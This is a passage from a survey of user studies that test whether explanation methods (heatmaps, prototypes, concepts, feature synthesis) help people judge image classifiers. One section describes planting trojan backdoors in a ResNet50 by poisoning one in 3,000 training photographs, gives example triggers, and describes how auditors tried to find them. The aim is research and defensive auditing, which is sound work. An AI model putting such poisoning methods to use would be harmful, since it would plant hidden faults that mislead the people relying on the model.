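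These scores come from an unusual mixture of photographs. A third were correctly classified, a third were ordinary errors, and a third were adversarial examples, so rejecting every label would have scored about 67%. The researchers therefore also estimated accuracy on natural photographs by weighting the answers to match how often easy and hard cases occur. On this estimate, people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence and 80.8% for a rule that accepts a label whenever the confidence is high enough. For dog breeds, the automatic rule reached 81.1%, and only people with the nearest photographs did better, at 82.9%. How useful an explanation was depended on the method, how common errors were, and what the user already knew.

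In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the class names to make it harder for participants to rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw explanations for four bird species and had to choose the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they were right 71.2% of the time when the network's first choice was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. The heatmaps helped people recover the network's choice but gave them almost no help in correcting its mistakes, when a human check matters most.

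### Believing wrong predictions

In another task, Kim and colleagues showed people one prediction at a time with its explanation and asked whether they believed the prediction. Besides Grad-CAM, they tested three classifiers that produce their own explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions, ProtoPNet compares regions with patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree makes such comparisons one after another in a decision tree. Each result in the table comes from 50 people judging predictions about birds.

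| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

Judging predictions individually can be less accurate than accepting them all. At the Grad-CAM rates, people accept 72.4% of correct predictions and reject 32.8% of incorrect ones. If the network is right 80% of the time, they judge 0.8 × 72.4% + 0.2 × 32.8%, or about 64%, of cases correctly, compared with 80% if they accepted every prediction. At these rates, individual judgement is more accurate than both accepting everything and rejecting everything only if the network is right between about 48% and 54% of the time.

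Kim and colleagues attribute the high belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. Their experiment had no group without explanations, so it does not establish that the explanations caused this belief. They left that group out because, with the class names hidden, its members would have had nothing to base their answers on. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the fine-grained ratings of vague ideas that HIVE asks people for are unreliable, and that HIVE hides the activation values that classifiers such as ProtoPNet use. The second objection weakens the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree more than those for the heatmaps.

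Nguyen and colleagues compared people who saw an explanation with people who saw only the network's confidence. Those who saw an explanation tended to accept more labels, except those shown the heatmap of the prominent object. On adversarial photographs of dogs, where every label was wrong, adding an explanation tended to make people agree with the network. Explanations can therefore increase misplaced trust, though the effect varies with the kind of explanation and photograph.

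People also value explanations for reasons other than accuracy. Participants in the HIVE studies said they would switch from a model with explanations to one without only if the new model were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points in low-risk uses and 10.9 in high-risk uses. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores.

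### Finding out what a network relies on

Errors on individual photographs may share a cause, such as a hospital tag that a medical classifier has learned to use. To test whether people can find such causes, researchers need networks whose biases they already know. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of two kinds of imaginary animal, built from blocks, that differ in leg position. They also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the animal's kind, then changed one attribute at a time to confirm that the network relied on them.

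Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw only a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's output. A second saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered gradually to change the output. A third saw concepts that matrix factorisation had extracted from a hidden layer, each illustrated by five pictures with the corresponding region highlighted. The analysis covers 192 people. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

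| Attribute | Does the network rely on it? | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted pictures overall. They revealed the colour bias more reliably, but they also changed the background slightly, and some participants took this as evidence that the background mattered. People who saw concepts did worse than chance on every attribute. They overlooked real influences and accepted false ones. Many expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, and were confused when it marked the whole animal.

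This is an important warning for displays with neuron groups, which use a similar factorisation. But the concepts in this experiment differed from the 2018 groups. The network's activations could be negative, so the factorisation lacked the constraint that makes groups additive. The concepts were only weakly related to the output (correlations of 0.21 to 0.34) and were shown without feature images or attributions. Colour and shape also occupy the same pixels, so highlighting a region could not separate them. A feature image might separate them, but a designer should test that before relying on it.

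The participants at least knew which five attributes to consider. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when people don't know what to look for. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some classifiers were sound, and others relied on a signal the researchers had added to the training photographs. Only some participants learned that such signals were possible.

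The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores for concept activation vectors, or the training photographs that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median rating, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
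| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential photographs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned people to reject the faulty model, and that only concept scores did so after a warning. This is true of clear rejections, but heatmaps and concept scores did lower unwarned people's ratings of the faulty model from 4 to 3, so they may have noticed that something was wrong without being sure. Concept scores depend on such a warning because they test only signals that someone has thought of. The rating is also an imperfect measure of detection. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

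Adebayo and colleagues also compared explanations automatically and found a risk of false alarms. On pictures with a visible tag, four attribution methods tended to mark the tag even when the model did not use it. With a blurred background, which has no clear outline, the methods were poor at revealing a real dependence. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism and argues that some explanations may detect unknown signals. It measures how well explanations can separate models with a spurious correlation from models without one. Explanations must differ between the two kinds of model for detection to be possible, but a person who has only one model to inspect may not notice the difference.

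### Searching for planted faults

Heatmaps need a photograph that contains the cause of the fault. If no such photograph is at hand, an investigator has to produce the cause from the network itself, and this is where feature visualisation should have an advantage. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this by planting 12 faults in a ResNet50. Each fault, called a trojan, linked a trigger to a wrong class. There were three types:

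- A small patch pasted into the photograph. For example, a smiley face made the network answer "bullfrog" in 95.8% of cases.
- A style applied to the whole photograph. A jellybean texture turned 96.0% of piggy banks into rulers.
- An object that occurs naturally in the photograph. A fork made the network answer "cicada" in 30.8% of cases.

The researchers planted each patch or style by altering and relabelling only one in 3,000 training photographs. The network's accuracy on normal photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the 12 faults.

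The researchers first ran 16 attribution methods on photographs that already contained a trigger patch and measured how well the heatmaps matched the patch's outline. Few clearly outperformed a simple edge detector. The researchers then tested seven methods that synthesise images without such photographs, and measured how much the images helped people identify the triggers. Each method produced 100 images per fault, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's objective.

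Four of the seven were versions of feature visualisation. Two made images for the output unit of the wrong class. The other two doubled the activation of each unit in the last hidden layer, picked the ten that raised the wrong class most, and made images for those. This approach closely resembles the 2018 channel view.

The best existing method on average, ahead of all four, was robust feature-level adversaries, which uses an image generator to design a patch that causes the wrong answer when pasted into many different photographs. It probably did better because its objective is closer to the investigator's question. Feature visualisation can produce anything that activates the class unit, including ordinary features of a bullfrog, while an adversarial patch has to outweigh the evidence in another photograph. Casper and colleagues judged that the synthesis tools as a group achieved more than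 the heatmaps with less information, but still had much room for improvement.

The test was easier than a real audit because the methods were given the class each fault produced. An investigator might have to search all 1,000 classes without knowing whether there was any fault to find. The test was also easier because trojans tend to be unusually strong associations. But it was harder in that participants could not test an idea by altering photographs and running the network again, as an investigator would.

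### Concept relevance propagation

Among these methods, concept relevance propagation (CRP) is the most direct successor to the 2018 designs, and it combines attribution with natural examples. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced CRP, which extends LRP to single channels. Suppose the score for "dog" is 10, and LRP assigns 6 of it to a fur channel, 3 to an eye channel and 1 to the other channels in the layer. An ordinary heatmap sends all 10 back to the pixels, where the contributions mix. CRP sets the shares of every channel except fur to zero at this layer and sends back only the 6. The result shows which parts of the photograph contributed to the score through the fur channel, and a second pass does the same for the eye channel.

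The display then has to show what the fur channel detects. The dataset photographs that activate it most strongly might include a cat on a rug, which contributes nothing to "dog". Relevance maximisation therefore ranks photographs by the channel's relevance to the class instead of its activation, and CRP hides the parts of each photograph that did not contribute. A channel can have different examples for different classes, which helps when the network uses one detector for several purposes.

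In a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap marks mainly the bird's head. CRP separates a channel for red spots and one for black eyes, both on the head, from channels for dots on the body. The dotted texture contributes most. The researchers named these channels by looking at the examples, so the names are as provisional as those for feature images.

Achtibat and colleagues report a user study in which CRP combined with relevance maximisation had advantages over several kinds of ordinary heatmap. This supports showing what the network detected as well as where. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that example photographs alone could be more useful than heatmaps, so a study would also need to include people who see only the photographs to establish that the combination is needed.

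### Trained investigators with hours to spend

Defenders of exploratory interfaces can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong people for too short a time. Sessions lasted five to eight minutes in Colin and colleagues' study and averaged between about seven and 14 minutes in HIVE. Most participants were lay people looking at fixed pictures, whereas an investigator with a 2018 display can move between layers, compare classes, and form and test a hypothesis. The case studies of GoogLeNet and the CoinRun agent show that such work can lead to correct explanations that hold up in an experiment.

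The reply is a good reason not to conclude from a low score in a crowd study that the interfaces don't help experts, and Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend studies that last days or weeks. But the reply does not show that the interfaces do help experts, and the little evidence on expertise is not encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The five with Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six with nearest photographs 76.7%. These groups are tiny, but lay people also did better with nearest photographs. In the earlier experiments on single GoogLeNet channels, experts did not do significantly better than lay people.

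More time might help investigators understand the display better, or it might only let them run more tests on the network and discard their wrong ideas, in which case a sorted grid of photographs might be an equally good source of ideas. These studies cannot separate the two effects. None of the experiments above gave trained users the 2018 displays and compared them with colleagues who had the same time and access to the network but not the displays. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023 and used image classifiers such as VGG16 and ResNet50, so they provide little evidence about displays for language models.

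### Designing a test for a given use

Before evaluating a display, a team should decide what people will use it for, because the task determines what to compare the display with and how it is most likely to seem useful when it isn't.

| Use | Task for participants | Comparison group sees | Result that could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Predict it for new photographs, without the explanation | Photographs and predictions | High accuracy from always giving the commonest answer |
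| Notice errors | Accept or reject single predictions | Label and confidence | A gain that comes only from rejecting more often |
| Find a bias | Say which features matter, including some that don't | Photographs sorted by output | A high score from calling everything relevant |
| Find an unknown fault | Examine sound and faulty models without a hint | The same photographs and tools, without the display | Correct detections with many false alarms |
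| Decide when to rely on the model | Make the final decision in realistic cases | The model's advice alone | Greater trust in right and wrong advice alike |

Colin and colleagues showed the explanation only during training, which prevents it from revealing the answer during the test. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) describes a variant for users who want to know what would happen if something changed, in which participants predict the network's score when only certain patches of the photograph are visible.

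To test explanations for a use such as auditing, researchers should recruit auditors and let them work as they normally do. They could plant faults like those Casper and colleagues used in some models and leave others sound. Every auditor would get several hours, the training photographs and permission to run the model on altered images, but only half would have the display. The researchers would then record how many faults each group found, how long this took, and how often they reported a fault in a sound model. If 30% of auditors find a given fault without the display and the researchers hope for 60% with it, they would need about 42 auditors in each group, by a standard calculation. They would need fewer if each auditor examined several models, provided that the order varied and nobody saw the same fault twice.

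Tests with lay people are much cheaper. Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one explanation with their sorted pictures would cost about £1,400, and Kim and colleagues paid 70 US dollars for one study with 50 people. Even a cheap study needs careful rules for excluding participants. Sixt and colleagues set theirs in advance, but after reading the written answers they removed nine of the 80 people who saw sorted pictures and 21 of the 80 who saw concepts. If a display confuses people, their answers are part of the result, so the team should also report the scores with everyone included.
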